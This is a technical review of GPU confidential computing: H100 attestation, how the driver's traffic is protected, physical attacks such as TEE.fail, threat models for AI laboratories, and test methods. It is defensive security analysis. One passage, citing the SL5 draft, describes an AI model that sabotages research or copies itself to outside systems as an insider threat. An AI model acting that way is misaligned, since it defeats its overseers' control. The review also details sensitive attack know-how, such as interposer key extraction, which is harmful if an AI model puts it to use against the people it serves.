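When a customer's program sends a batch of prompts to the GPU, software in the virtual machine encrypts the batch and copies it to the staging buffer. The GPU fetches the encrypted batch by direct memory access, checks that nobody has altered it, and decrypts it into the protected region. The replies return the same way, encrypted with a different key. If this works as described, the operator can see that data is moving but cannot read it. Earlier researchers had reconstructed neural networks by monitoring PCIe and memory traffic, and encryption makes that harder.

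Customers don't have to change their applications, because the driver and firmware do the extra work. To make this possible, NVIDIA had to add separate protection to many existing data paths, each with its own format. Gu and colleagues argue that this made the system more complicated and gave attackers more places to attack.

### The processors that enforce the boundary

Three small processors and a set of copy engines handle most of the security work inside the GPU. The researchers could observe the driver's communication with these components but not their internal operation.

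| Part | Role in confidential computing | Evidence for that role |
|---|---|---|
| Foundation Security Processor (FSP) | Starts early and checks the GSP's firmware | Recorded start-up commands; the check itself is out of sight |
| GPU System Processor (GSP) | Agrees on keys with the driver and carries out its commands | Recorded commands and replies |
| SEC2 | Sets up the protected region, signs the attestation report, checks signed commands | Mostly patents, plus the signed commands that the driver sends |
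| Copy engines | Encrypt data leaving the protected region and decrypt data entering it | NVIDIA's descriptions, plus recorded keys and queues |

SEC2's role in attestation is uncertain, because an NVIDIA talk assigns that role to the FSP. Gu and colleagues consider the difference unimportant for security, since the customer has to trust both components. It would matter a good deal to a reviewer, though, because it determines which firmware to examine.

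Under confidential computing, once a compute unit has used the protected region, the hardware stops it from accessing any memory outside. A faulty or malicious GPU program therefore can't directly copy the customer's prompts into memory that the operator can read. Data has to leave through a copy engine, which encrypts it. NVIDIA's GPUs already had a similar rule for films, which stops most parts of the chip from copying decoded frames out of a protected area.

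The copy engines also defend against replay, in which the operator records an encrypted message and resends it later. Each channel keeps a counter that changes with every message and is used in the encryption. An old message no longer matches the counter, so it fails the check.

SEC2 can decrypt data and verify signatures, but it can't encrypt. The researchers noticed that the driver creates keys for messages to SEC2 but none for messages from it. This leaves some of the signals SEC2 sends unprotected, and the researchers could not explain the choice.

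### A chain of signatures

These protections are of little use unless the GPU's firmware is genuine. At start-up, each part authenticates the next. The order, which Gu and colleagues took from a post on NVIDIA's developer forum, starts with a separate Microchip controller, if the board has one, followed by the FSP, the GSP and finally SEC2.

The FSP contains start-up code that nobody can change after manufacture. Both this code and the Microchip controller check the FSP's main firmware. The driver then gives the FSP the location of a small first program for the GSP, along with the program's hash, signature and public key. If the FSP accepts the program, the program starts on the GSP, then fetches and authenticates the main GSP firmware.

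Both pieces of GSP firmware come with the driver, so NVIDIA can update them without changing the chip. The first is included in the driver's source code as a prebuilt binary.

Much less is known about how SEC2 starts. The researchers could not determine how the GSP checks SEC2's firmware or how NVIDIA updates it. They assume that NVIDIA signs the firmware and that the GSP checks the signature with a key stored in the chip. That would be a normal design, and nothing suggests that NVIDIA did otherwise. But the gap matters because SEC2 is one of the most sensitive components. According to the patents, it is the only part that can read the GPU's identity key.

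Even a complete chain of signatures doesn't rule out programming errors. The worst bug Google found in its 2023 review of Intel TDX was in a program that Intel had signed.

### What attestation proves

Before the main GSP firmware starts, the driver and the GSP agree on a shared secret using SPDM, a standard protocol for authenticating devices. They derive all their other keys from this secret. The H100 has 44 of these derived keys: six for the GSP, six for SEC2 and 32 for the eight copy engines. Each copy engine has four keys, one per direction for the kernel-mode driver and one per direction for ordinary programs.

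The customer also needs evidence that the device at the other end is a real NVIDIA GPU in confidential mode. NVIDIA burns a unique identity key into each chip during manufacture. At start-up, the GPU combines this secret with measurements of its firmware to create a second key, which signs attestation reports. A program in the protected virtual machine, the verifier, then checks the GPU in three steps:

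1. It collects five certificates that link the GPU's keys to NVIDIA. Two come from the GPU and three from the driver. The verifier replaces the last one, the root certificate, with its own copy, in case someone has tampered with the driver. It also asks an NVIDIA service whether NVIDIA has revoked any of them.
2. It requests a signed report from the GPU. The report has 64 records, each with a hash of a component such as firmware or settings.
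3. It downloads NVIDIA's list of correct hashes for the driver and firmware versions in the report, and compares them with the GPU's.

If everything matches, the customer can switch the GPU to its ready state and start sending data.

The study's findings on attestation are among its better-established, because the researchers captured real reports and certificates from the driver and from NVIDIA's published verification tools. But they could not check how the GPU takes the measurements. CENSUS's *Challenging the Boundaries of CC* is another outside evaluation of attestation, for H100s with Intel's TDX on Google's cloud.

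In the third step, the verifier looks up the hashes for whatever version the GPU reports, so an old version with a known flaw could presumably match its own list. To prevent this, NVIDIA would have to withdraw the old list, or the customer would have to require a recent version. The customer also relies at every step on NVIDIA, which supplies the identity key, the certificates, the revocation service and the list of correct hashes.

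### The register scan

Confidential mode turns on a firewall that blocks the host from most of the GPU's control registers. NVIDIA says a limited number stay open for managing the device. Gu and colleagues had no documentation of the registers, so they could measure only how much the firewall hides.

The test used two H100s, one in ordinary mode and one in confidential mode. A program acting as a hostile host read each GPU's entire 16-megabyte register window four bytes at a time, in about 4.2 million reads per GPU.

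| Result of the read | Ordinary mode | Confidential mode |
|---|---|---|
| A value other than zero | 7.94% | 0.02% |
| Zero | 11.81% | 99.78% |
| An error code | 80.25% | 0.19% |

The firewall hides nearly everything. It returns zero for hidden registers, so an attacker can't tell whether a register is protected or unused. But 1,042 fields still returned values, and the researchers asked NVIDIA what these fields are and why the host needs them.

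The number of fields alone isn't enough to judge how dangerous they are, because a thousand fields with temperatures and version numbers would be harmless, while one that revealed a secret could be serious. NVIDIA could settle this by publishing a list of what each field contains. Without one, an outsider would have to investigate each field separately. The scan also only read registers, so it didn't test whether the host can write to any of them.

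### Six routes between CPU and GPU

The researchers then looked at data moving through the staging buffer while programs were running. They found six kinds of route and rated each for confidentiality (whether the host could read something it shouldn't) and integrity (whether the host could change something without detection). The table shows the worse of the two ratings.

| Route | What it carries | What the host can learn or change | Worse rating |
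|---|---|---|---|
| Commands to the GSP | The driver's requests and the GSP's replies | Most of the metadata | Confirmed weakness |
| Memory transfers through the GSP | Small blocks of data, up to 4 kilobytes in the tests | The approximate size, from timing | Low risk |
| Memory faults | Reports of invalid memory accesses | When a new fault occurs | Low risk |
| Unified memory | Commands that manage memory shared by CPU and GPU | Queue entries in a set-up channel | Confirmed weakness |
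| Memory clearing | Commands that erase freed memory | The commands and the signals that they have finished | Confirmed weakness |
| CUDA | Prompts, weights and GPU programs | Unknown | Not rated |

The researchers decoded 1,588 types of command that the driver sends to the GSP. The driver encrypts the content of these commands, and the GSP encrypts its replies. But from the hypervisor, the researchers could see the staging buffer's address table, queue positions and headers in plain text. The table contains its own address, which makes it easy to recognise in memory.

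A host that reads this metadata can see when the driver sends commands and sometimes infer their type from their length. It can also change the queue positions, which might make the GPU skip a command, repeat it or run it out of order. The researchers saw the metadata in plain text, so the leak is certain. They rated the manipulation as a low-risk possibility and reported no attack that used it. They recommend encrypting the metadata as well.

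**Memory transfers through the GSP.** The driver uses the GSP to transfer small pieces of data in the protected region. The researchers timed 4,394 of these transfers over the life of one virtual machine. Transfers of 8 to 256 bytes took about the same time, because most of that time went to sending the command. Transfers of 4,096 bytes took noticeably longer. A host could therefore tell large transfers from small ones, which reveals much less than the side channels that identify a neighbour's model. Making every transfer take equally long, or adding random delays, would hide the difference.

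When a GPU program uses an invalid address, the GPU has to report a memory fault to the driver. The researchers wrote a program that caused such faults on purpose and found that the GSP encrypts the reports. The host can still see a counter in one of the open registers change each time a new report arrives, but this reveals very little because faults are rare in a working program.

Commands on the unified memory route can do sensitive things, such as writing page-table entries. To send them safely, the driver first uses SEC2 to set up 16 protected channels. The later commands are encrypted or stay inside the protected region, but the queue entries of the first channel are neither encrypted nor signed. A host could try to point the queue at its own commands, but this would probably fail because SEC2 checks each command's signature and the host doesn't have the key. The paper treats the remaining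 risk to integrity as low.

The driver signs each command to erase memory, so the host can't change it without detection. The host can still read the commands. It can also tamper with the signal SEC2 sends when it finishes, because SEC2 can't encrypt that signal. A false signal might cause the driver to treat memory as clear before SEC2 had erased it. The operator would not automatically gain access to the old data, which would still be inside the protected region. When SEC2 resets the GPU, it also wipes the memory and deletes the keys before the host can see either.

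The CUDA route carries the data that customers most want to protect, but the researchers could not rate it. The work happens inside NVIDIA's closed runtime and user-mode driver, without passing through the parts that outsiders can read, so the researchers' account of how the route works is a reasoned guess. By replacing an open-source encryption library with a modified copy, they saw that CUDA encrypts data and which keys it uses. They could not establish whether it protects everything it should, such as the settings for starting a GPU program.

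None of the weaknesses on the five rated routes exposed a prompt, a model's weights or an encryption key. The design otherwise appears to protect the contents of commands and data, and most of the weaknesses look less serious than the driver and container flaws of 2024 and 2025. But these results are not evidence that the CUDA route is secure, which a reviewer with NVIDIA's source code could check directly.

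Gu and colleagues reported all their findings to NVIDIA's product security team. Their paper and its appendices include no reply, so it is unclear whether NVIDIA regards any of the gaps as flaws or plans to close them. Newer versions of the driver have two separate keys for memory clearing, whereas older versions used a key shared with another route. One of the new keys is still unused, and the researchers speculate that NVIDIA may use it later to encrypt the commands.

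### TEE.fail and the CPU's side of the bargain

The GPU's protection depends on the virtual machine that controls it. That virtual machine holds the session keys, as well as the customer's data before the GPU receives it. Gu and colleagues conclude that an attacker who compromises the virtual machine has effectively defeated the GPU's protection too.

In October 2025, researchers from Georgia Tech, Purdue University and the company Synkhronix showed a way to do this in *TEE.fail*. TEE stands for trusted execution environment, a general term for protected areas such as these virtual machines. The attacker places a device called an interposer between the CPU and its memory and records the traffic. Earlier work had put the cost of such equipment at about $170,000. The researchers built theirs for less than $1,000, according to The Hacker News' *New TEE.Fail Side-Channel Attack* (2025).

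The CPU encrypts everything it sends to this memory, but Intel and AMD use deterministic encryption. If the CPU writes the same value to the same address twice, the same encrypted data appears on the wires both times. Someone watching the wires while a program handles a secret key can look for these repetitions and gradually work out the key without breaking the memory encryption. AMD's newest processors have a feature that hides the encrypted data from software on the host, but it doesn't help here because the interposer reads the data from the wires.

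The researchers extracted keys from machines with Intel TDX and AMD SEV-SNP. In some cases they extracted the secret keys that sign the CPU's attestation reports from fully updated machines that still counted as trustworthy.

A stolen CPU attestation key also weakens GPU attestation. Normally, the CPU signs a statement for the remote customer that their software is running in a protected virtual machine, and a verifier inside that virtual machine checks the GPU. An operator who has stolen the key can run the software in an ordinary virtual machine and sign a false statement that it is protected. The operator can then read the memory that holds the prompts and the GPU's session keys, even if the GPU is genuine and its firmware unmodified. TEE.fail showed that GPU programs could run outside any protection and still pass NVIDIA's attestation.

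SecurityWeek points out that the attack needs physical access to the hardware. That rules out most criminals on the internet, but not the operator or a technician in the data centre, both among the people confidential computing is supposed to exclude. A stolen key may also be useful away from its original machine, because anyone who has it can sign a statement. A customer who doesn't check which machine signed the statement may not notice.

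TEE.fail was the third such physical attack within weeks, after Battering RAM and WireTap. Wombatech's *New physical attacks are quickly diluting secure enclave defenses* (2025) accuses companies of all sizes of exaggerating what secure enclaves can do. NVIDIA, AMD and Intel all assure customers that confidential data stays safe even when an attacker fully controls the operating system's kernel. The three attacks don't disprove that narrower claim, but a customer could easily take it to mean that the data is also safe from the data centre's staff.

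SC Media reports that neither Intel nor AMD plans to release mitigations. Replacing the deterministic encryption would probably require new hardware, so customers with current servers must rely on locks, cameras and the operator's staff for this part of their security.

### Management controllers

Gu and colleagues assume that an attacker may also change the GPU's settings through the server's management controller. Confidential computing should keep the customer's data secret even then. The attacker could use the controller to install different GPU firmware, but the GPU would reject any without a valid signature, and attestation should reveal any unexpected version.

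These controllers also have flaws. One let a privileged attacker crash the controller's services on AMD's MI300X. Such a crash is mostly an inconvenience for a customer worried about secrecy, but the operator loses control of an expensive accelerator, which is a serious problem, particularly if it happens on many machines at once.

Flaws that let someone take over the controller on the main board would be much worse on servers without confidential computing, where nothing prevents the host from reading GPU memory. The GPU's attestation report does not help customers judge this risk, because it covers only the GPU's own firmware and settings. An operator would have to provide separate evidence about the controller's firmware, such as a signed review under the S.A.F.E. programme.

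### What the guarantee leaves out

Confidential computing does not guarantee that the service will keep running. The operator can turn off the machine, withhold the GPU or refuse to deliver data, and the customer has no technical defence against this. This limit is hard to avoid because someone has to control the power supply.

It also excludes opening the GPU's package to probe the memory inside, which is reasonable for the H100, where several protective layers cover the HBM. NVIDIA's August 2025 release notes (NVIDIA, 2025) also list the RTX PRO 6000 Blackwell Server Edition as supporting confidential computing, but the argument is weaker for this card because its GDDR7 memory sits outside the processor's package. It is unclear whether NVIDIA encrypts the data in those chips. If not, someone with the right equipment might be able to read the data from the connections to the processor, as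 the TEE.fail team did with the CPU's memory.

Large models create another gap because they need several GPUs. NVIDIA's first confidential computing software supported only one GPU per virtual machine. A later mode, Protected PCIe, lets one virtual machine use all eight Hopper GPUs in a server. It encrypts traffic over PCIe but not over NVLink, because encryption would slow NVLink down, so a model's intermediate values travel between GPUs unencrypted. An attacker who tapped the NVLink connections or the switches that join them might read these values, but would need physical access and much faster equipment than an ordinary PCIe tap.

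### Blackwell and direct access

NVIDIA said it would add NVLink encryption with Blackwell, the generation after Hopper. Blackwell should also support Trusted I/O, which lets a virtual machine give a GPU direct access to its private memory once it has verified the GPU. The PCIe hardware would encrypt the whole connection, so the driver would no longer have to encrypt each item and copy it to a staging buffer. The change should make transfers faster and would remove the kind of plain-text metadata that Gu and colleagues found.

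Software support has lagged behind the chips. NVIDIA's *Secure AI with Blackwell and Hopper GPUs* covers both staging buffers and direct access, but the August 2025 release notes list support for Blackwell's B200 only as a single GPU with a staging buffer. Gu and colleagues found the same limit in the notes for driver version 590. Linux added initial support for PCIe encryption and device authentication in version 6.19 (February 2026), and its developers planned more for later versions. A customer who buys Blackwell for these features should therefore check which of them the installed driver and operating system support.

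The researchers tested only the H100, so the gaps they found may differ on Blackwell. Direct access could also let a firmware flaw expose more data. With a staging buffer, a compromised GPU can read the data the customer sends it, but not the rest of the virtual machine's private memory. Under Trusted I/O, the virtual machine must accept the GPU as part of its trusted computing base before the GPU can reach that memory. The IOMMU still limits which parts the GPU can access, but a flaw in the GPU's closed firmware could expose private data that the customer never meant to send to the GPU.

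## What a review must protect, and against whom

NVIDIA designed its confidential computing mainly to protect against the operator of the host. It offers little protection from a malicious supplier, because every check relies on keys and firmware from NVIDIA. Reviewers have to decide which attackers to consider before they test an accelerator.

Trail of Bits listed three needs at the end of its 2024 disclosure. The first was a threat model covering the types of data that GPUs process and how attackers might compromise them. The second was a study of the execution stack, to decide where and how to specify security properties and build them in. The third was extensive testing and auditing, which depends on the other two because testers can only check properties that someone has defined. According to *AI-Assisted Hardware Security Verification* (2026), chip engineers work in a similar order,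 identifying the assets, modeling the threats and then writing a test plan.

### Six assets and five attackers

An attacker might want a model's weights, its training data, users' prompts, the model's replies, or secret keys, including those that sign attestation reports. An attacker might also want to control the host computer or make the model's results wrong. *SoK* (Banerjee, Sahu and colleagues, 2024) surveys attacks on systems that combine several models. Its list of assets is similar, but adds the databases that supply models with recent information.

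These assets have different owners, who may need protection from one another. A company that rents a server may want to hide its weights from the cloud provider, while the company's users want to hide their prompts from both. Reviewers therefore have to ask who must not see each kind of data.

The table names a published flaw for each combination of asset and attacker, or shows a dash where none of the attacks discussed so far fits, although someone may have published one elsewhere. One entry is the Hermes Attack, which extracts whole neural networks from unencrypted PCIe traffic, according to *Surveying the Operational Cybersecurity and Supply Chain Threat Landscape* (2025). On a machine without confidential computing, control of the host usually exposes everything else, but flaws that give such control appear only in the last row.

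| Asset | Co-tenant | Untrusted program | Host operator | Supplier | Physical access |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Weights | GPUBreach | GPUBreach | Intel TDX debug-mode flaw | — | Hermes Attack |
| Prompts and replies | LeftoverLocals | LeftoverLocals | Intel TDX debug-mode flaw | — | Leaking at the Edge |
| Training data | GATEBLEED | GATEBLEED | Intel TDX debug-mode flaw | — | — |
| Correct results | GPUHammer | GPUHammer | — | — | — |
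| Secret keys | GPUBreach | GPUBreach | AMD Secure Processor buffer flaw | — | TEE.fail |
| Control of the host | CVE-2025-23266 | CVE-2025-23280 | Already has it | — | — |

The first two columns are nearly identical because co-tenants and untrusted programs both start with permission to run code on the machine. The flaws differ greatly in severity. GATEBLEED revealed only whether an example was in the training data, while GPUBreach exposed all of a GPU's memory. The table also combines flaws from different products. LeftoverLocals did not affect NVIDIA's GPUs, and nobody has shown GPUBreach working on a server card with HBM.

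The empty supplier column is weak evidence that suppliers are safe, because a university researcher can rent part of a GPU but can't easily tamper with one at the factory. *Surveying the Operational Cybersecurity and Supply Chain Threat Landscape* warns that a hardware Trojan, a malicious change to a chip's circuits, could corrupt a model or extract information.

The five positions also leave out people who only send prompts to a hosted model. Banerjee and colleagues call this position "remote software access" and rank it as the weakest. Guo and colleagues still overwrote a model's weights on an A100 by submitting only images, though they had planted the flaw that made this possible.

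Banerjee and colleagues put attackers with physical access to the hardware at the top of their ranking. Access alone is a poor guide to priorities, because far more people can rent part of a GPU than can enter a data centre. A reviewer should also consider how many people could gain each kind of access and how much they could spend.

### A cloud that rents slices of GPUs

For a cloud company that rents slices of GPUs to strangers, co-tenants are the most important attackers, because almost anyone can become a customer. Control of the host is the most important asset, because one customer who escapes to it can expose every other customer on the machine. A reviewer would therefore start with the kernel-mode driver and container software, then check every kind of memory that passes from one customer to the next.

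Side channels would usually come later, because a cloud company can reasonably fix a container escape before it deals with a neighbour who can identify a model. The conference reviewers who accepted Nazaraliyev and colleagues' study of Grace Hopper valued its detailed analysis of how the chip moves pages, but wrote that the paper would have been stronger if it had recovered a language model's input or output. They also found it unclear whether the attacks would work on other system architectures.

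A company that serves one model to many customers needs a different threat model, because those customers share a process. *Here is a GIFT* (2026) assumes that an attacker may take over the serving program and redirect one user's computation to another user's data. A small monitor in its own virtual machine keeps the users' data apart. The monitor has 5,600 lines of code, about an eighth as many as *GPUReplay* counted in the driver for Arm's Mali GPUs, so a thorough review is much more practical.

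The basic version of GIFT trusts the operating system and the hypervisor. A second version, GIFT-CC, does not, because its threat model includes an administrator who collects users' data for training. GIFT-CC uses confidential computing to keep the data secret from that administrator. This removes the host's software from the trusted computing base, but users then have to trust the hardware and firmware that provide confidential computing.

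### A laboratory that uses its own machines

A laboratory that trains models on machines only it uses has no paying co-tenants. *SL5 Standard for AI Security* (Thiergart, Tzfati and colleagues, 2026) describes a very demanding version of this case. It is a preliminary draft from the SL5 Task Force, a non-profit group that works with security staff from AI companies. SL5 means security that could plausibly stop the top-priority operations of the world's most capable attackers. The draft assumes an operation comparable to 1,000 experts working for years with up to $1 billion.

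For this laboratory, weights are among the most important assets, along with research and software that would help a rival build similar models. Correct results also matter, because an attacker might sabotage the research instead of stealing it. Suppliers, insiders and people with physical access are much higher-priority threats than they are for the cloud company.

The draft therefore requires encrypted links between accelerators and tamper protection wherever data is unencrypted. The accelerator itself must be able to block the host from its memory, whatever software the host runs. Current products don't meet all these requirements. Thiergart and colleagues note that Blackwell's memory isolation depends on a protected environment on the CPU, and that commercial threat models exclude physical attacks. TEE.fail showed that an attacker with physical access could undermine the CPU's part of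 this protection.

The draft also covers "composition attacks", in which a hostile host combines approved operations to leak data. For example, if one approved program copies blocks of memory and another sends out results, the host could try to use the first to put weights where the second expects results. The firmware could prevent this by accepting operations only in an approved order. Alternatively, the laboratory could combine the operations into larger GPU programs and check that those don't leak data.

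### Whether sole use solves the problem

A laboratory that shares its GPUs with nobody would be partly right to dismiss most published attacks. Leaks between MIG partitions don't matter if it never partitions a GPU. It can also refuse to run unsigned code, which a cloud company can hardly do because its business is running customers' code.

But the laboratory still runs outside software, such as downloaded models and open-source packages. Its AI agents may also write code. The draft's primary use case is a laboratory that has almost fully automated its AI research, with models writing and running their own experiments. Thiergart and colleagues allow some of this code to run without a full human review, but only in confined environments with limited privileges, separate from the enclaves that hold the most sensitive weights. In those enclaves, all code must be tested and signed.

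The confined experiments will often need accelerators too, so their confinement depends partly on the GPU driver and container software. Malicious code in an experiment could exploit the same kinds of flaws that a cloud customer could. Sole use of a GPU might even help a long-running experiment carry out the GPUThor attack, which took days of sole access with ECC on.

The draft treats an AI model that sabotages research or tries to copy itself to outside systems as a kind of insider threat, but leaves specific defences to later versions. Many existing defences would help against such a model, because a driver has to reject a harmful request whether it comes from a stranger's program, a compromised package or an AI agent. The driver should therefore remain a high priority for the laboratory.

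### Whether thieves would use stolen passwords instead

Someone who wants a model's weights might just steal an employee's password. If that password is enough to download the weights, reviewing GPU firmware is a poor use of a security budget. Attackers have exploited phone GPU drivers in practice, but the server GPU attacks discussed so far were researchers' demonstrations.

The term SL5 comes from RAND's 2024 report *Securing AI Model Weights*. Thiergart and colleagues' draft builds on that term and covers networks, buildings, machines, staff and suppliers, so accelerators are only a small part of it. Most companies should probably secure their accounts before they commission a review of GPU firmware.

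The argument is weaker for a laboratory that has already secured its accounts. The draft requires two authorised people to approve critical operations on weights, so one stolen password would not be enough to carry one out. It also limits how fast data can leave the enclave. Suppose the weights take up 1 terabyte and the connection carries at most 10 kilobytes per second (both numbers are invented). Copying the weights out would take more than three years, even if nobody noticed.

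This limit works only if the weights are much larger than the results that need to leave the enclave. It also doesn't protect small secrets such as signing keys, so the accelerator has to protect those in another way.

A thief could also combine a password with a hardware or driver flaw. An ordinary employee's password might let the thief run GPU programs but not read the weights, and a driver flaw could then let the thief read them. Banerjee and colleagues argue that such combinations let attackers start with less access. In their example, a malicious prompt triggers a bug in a software library, causing repeated memory accesses that change the model's weights through Rowhammer.

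Laboratories also can't put off securing accelerators until they have dealt with every easier route of attack. Hardware security features take years to develop, and Thiergart and colleagues warn that buyers have to approach vendors while a chip's architecture can still be changed. A laboratory that waits too long may be unable to buy the protection it needs.

### Chips that must resist their owners

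Some proposals would use AI chips to verify international agreements or enforce export rules. For example, a chip might report how much computation it has done, or run only in approved countries. *Timing and Memory Telemetry on GPUs for AI Governance* (2026) belongs to this field and cites work on hardware-enabled guarantees and NVIDIA's confidential computing.

These proposals need hardware that resists its owner, which is harder to build than protection for the cloud company or the laboratory, because those owners want the protection to work. An owner who wants to break an agreement can keep the chip for years, open it, and practise on spare copies. If they extract a signing key, they may be able to send inspectors false reports that look genuine. A favourable review of a GPU for cloud use would therefore be weak evidence that it could enforce a treaty.

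Copy protection for films already has a smaller requirement of this kind. According to Khronos' *Protected Memory*, a program might add captions to a protected film but should not be able to copy the film into unprotected memory. Flaws can undermine similar barriers. Imagination Technologies' *GPU Register value contents leaked from secure workloads to non-secure world* (2026) reports that ordinary applications could extract register values from secure workloads on the company's GPUs. The company has updated its driver software to prevent this.

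### Where to enforce a rule

The second need Trail of Bits identified was to decide where in the stack to specify and enforce security. The choice depends mainly on the attacker, because a protection has to be in a layer the attacker doesn't control. The kernel-mode driver can keep co-tenants apart, but the host's operator may be able to replace it, so protection against the operator has to come from the accelerator's own firmware or hardware. If the attacker has physical access, the chip and its package also have to resist tampering.

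A malicious supplier is the hardest adversary to guard against because it may control every layer inside the device. For network links between sites, the SL5 draft requires two encryption devices from different manufacturers in series, so that a flaw in one doesn't expose the data. A GPU has no simple equivalent because it has to decrypt the data to use it. A laboratory could repeat important calculations on another vendor's chips and compare the results. This might reveal sabotage, but it would be expensive and would give a second supplier a chance to steal the weights.

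### What Vulkan requires

A security specification would turn these decisions into written rules. The closest existing example is the passage in the Vulkan standard that Trail of Bits cited. Under Khronos' *Fundamentals*, a program that misuses Vulkan must not harm the operating system or other applications using Vulkan. The operating system's guarantees about memory between processes "must not be violated by a Vulkan implementation for any memory allocation". For example, if the operating system sets all newly allocated memory to zero, Vulkan must do the same for the allocations it controls.

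This rule is useful, but it normally requires only as much protection as the operating system itself guarantees. A vendor might also argue that "memory allocation" doesn't include registers or local memory, which a program doesn't allocate in the same way as device memory, though Trail of Bits considered LeftoverLocals a clear violation. The rule also doesn't protect against a host operator who controls the operating system, and it doesn't apply to CUDA programs, which don't use Vulkan.

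When Trail of Bits published its findings, Khronos said it was exploring changes to its specifications and conformance tests. An optional Vulkan extension from April 2025, *VK_EXT_zero_initialize_device_memory*, which Khronos has ratified, lets a program request device memory already set to zero. By default, Vulkan still doesn't guarantee that new device memory is clear. A similar feature for local memory dates from 2020. Khronos says that web browsers and other applications that run untrusted content commonly clear this memory to defeat "memory-scraping attacks".

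Neither feature would have stopped LeftoverLocals on its own, because the memory is cleared only if the program receiving it requests this. A browser can make the request on behalf of a web page, but an attacker's own program would omit it. It is unclear whether Khronos has added a conformance test for data left in local memory.

### Three properties precise enough to test

A testable property has to specify what an attacker must not be able to observe or do. A rule that no program may read uninitialised local memory sounds precise, but is hard to test. *Towards Standardized Evaluation of GPU Memory Safety with GMSBench* (2026) describes a benchmark for tools that detect memory errors. Its developers could not establish reliable correct answers for this kind of read, so they had no sound basis for scoring the tools. These three sample properties focus on the result instead:

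1. After a GPU program finishes or crashes, no other process can recover any value it left in local memory, registers or freed device memory.
2. While an accelerator holds decrypted data for a confidential virtual machine, any attempt by the host to read that data gives the same result whatever the data is. The accelerator blocks the host before decrypting anything, and encrypts or erases the data before allowing access again.
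3. Once the GPU detects a memory error it can't correct, neither a program nor a page-table lookup can use the damaged data.

The first property covers all three kinds of leftover data that AMD acknowledged in 2024 and 2025. It also rules out Mesa's method of clearing local memory in a separate step.

The second is based on requirements in the SL5 draft, which apply even if the host has full administrative privileges. The order of the steps matters because a host that kept access even briefly after decryption could copy the data.

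The A6000 violated the third property in the GPUThor tests, because programs could briefly go on using the damaged data.

None of these properties covers timing. A specification could limit how accurately one customer may infer another's activity, or state that it doesn't protect against side channels. Without such a rule, NVIDIA could decide that the leak Nazaraliyev and colleagues found on the GH200 was not a security issue, and customers had no agreed standard for challenging that decision.

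## What a review must test, layer by layer

The sample properties for leftover data, host access and damaged memory are precise enough to test, but testing them takes very different levels of access. Anyone with an account on a shared GPU can look for leftover data. Checking that the host can never learn anything about decrypted data requires the chip's design files, which normally only the vendor has. Reviewers therefore must plan tests around what the vendor will show them and record any questions they could not answer.

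| Layer | Question | Method and access | A pass | What a pass leaves open |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Chip design | Can anything the host reads depend on protected data? | Simulation and proof, with the vendor's design files | The property holds in every block examined | Manufacturing faults, blocks too large to prove |
| Memory | Can one user recover or change another's data? | Marker and Rowhammer tests, with an ordinary account and several cards | No marker or flip in a stated number of trials | Other attack patterns, other cards |
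| Firmware and start-up | Does the device run only genuine, current firmware, and is that firmware sound? | Bad firmware images on spare devices, plus audit and proof with source code | The device refuses every bad image, and critical code has proofs | Errors in the specification, physical faults |
| Kernel-mode driver | Can a program's request corrupt the operating system? | Audit and fuzzing, with source code and test machines | Reviewers have read every type of request and explained every crash | Rare timing between requests |
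| User-mode libraries, containers | Can a hostile file control privileged code or a GPU program? | Hostile images and inputs, with source code where possible | Privileged code checks everything it takes from the image | Closed libraries, later versions |
| Links, network adapters | Can someone read the traffic, or a device reach forbidden memory? | Traffic capture and memory-access tests, with administrator rights | No marker on the link, no forbidden access | Routes that the tests did not use |
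| Management controller | Can someone on the network take over the server? | Audit and fuzzing, with the controller's source code | No route from limited to full rights | Flaws in later firmware |

### Memory tests and what a clean run proves

Trail of Bits wrote versions of its marker test for Vulkan, OpenCL, and Apple and Android apps. Compilers tend to delete reads and writes that seem to have no purpose, and the researchers say preventing this takes trial and error. A reviewer should therefore first run the test on a GPU known to leak. Otherwise, a result of all zeros might only mean that the compiler removed the test.

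Suppose the reviewer runs the test *n* times and never finds the marker. If each run leaks with probability *p*, the chance of *n* clean runs is (1 − *p*)ⁿ. The 95% upper bound is the value of *p* that makes this chance 5%, which is 1 − 0.05^(1/*n*). For large *n*, this is close to 3/*n*, because the natural logarithm of 0.05 is about −3. After 3,000 clean runs, the reviewer can be 95% confident that the GPU leaks in no more than one run in 1,000.

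Even a low leak rate can be unsafe, because an attacker can run a program many times. If one run in 1,000 leaks, an attacker who tries 10,000 times can expect ten leaks. To keep the chance of any leak in *m* attempts below about 1%, the reviewer needs about 300 × *m* clean runs. For a million attempts, that means 300 million runs, which would take about three and a half days, assuming each takes a millisecond. If the reviewer can also read the code that clears the memory and show that it always runs before the next user's program, the result depends much less on the number of runs.

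The formula also assumes independent trials, so repeated runs on one card are weak evidence about other cards. If a reviewer picks one model at random from a vendor's range and it passes, then by the exact formula up to 95% of the range could still leak. Trail of Bits' clean result on one phone with an Imagination GPU was therefore consistent with Google later finding the leak on other devices.

The same reasoning applies to Rowhammer. If a reviewer hammers half a gigabyte and sees no flips, the upper bound is 6 flips per gigabyte, or 288 on a 48-gigabyte card, assuming vulnerable cells are spread evenly. The bound covers only the attack pattern the reviewer tried. On the RTX A6000, one pattern produced about 16 flips per gigabyte and a later one over 114,000. Memory makers know how their defences choose which rows to refresh, so they could design more effective patterns than an outsider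 can.

### Tests before and after manufacture

Engineers write a chip's design in a language that resembles source code, and they can test the design before production begins. Islam and colleagues note that finding a flaw at this stage can avoid an expensive new production run.

The sample property about host access is well suited to testing at this stage. A tool can simulate two copies of the design, giving them the same commands from the host but different data in protected memory. If anything the host can read differs between the copies, the design leaks. Simulation can miss leaks because it covers only the commands it tries. A formal proof covers every possible sequence of commands but quickly becomes impractical for large designs, so reviewers would use proofs for small, critical blocks, such as the one that filters the host's reads.

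Islam and colleagues also describe ways to look for physical weaknesses in a design. The SCATE framework estimates how much power the finished chip will use and checks whether that could reveal secrets. SoFI tests whether a fault could break a stated security property, but it may miss faults caused by a new method.

On a finished chip, reviewers can run tests at full speed but see much less of what happens inside. To measure a side channel, they record the chip's power use or timing many times with each of two secrets, then check whether the two sets of recordings differ statistically. To test for faults, they briefly disturb the clock or the voltage and see whether the chip skips a security check. Islam and colleagues cite research in which disturbing the clock made an AI system crash or give wrong predictions. A chip that passes may still fail a test with a better probe or more recordings.

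### Signing, rollback and debug access

NIST SP 800-193 is a US government guideline on the resilience of firmware. It covers protecting firmware from unauthorised changes, detecting corruption and recovering from it. By 2022, NVIDIA had 20 engineers building GPU firmware to this guideline, including the parts that start, update and recover the device, according to AdaCore's *NVIDIA*, a case study. Reviewers can check the same aims on a spare device:

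- They change one byte of a genuine firmware image. The device should refuse to run it.
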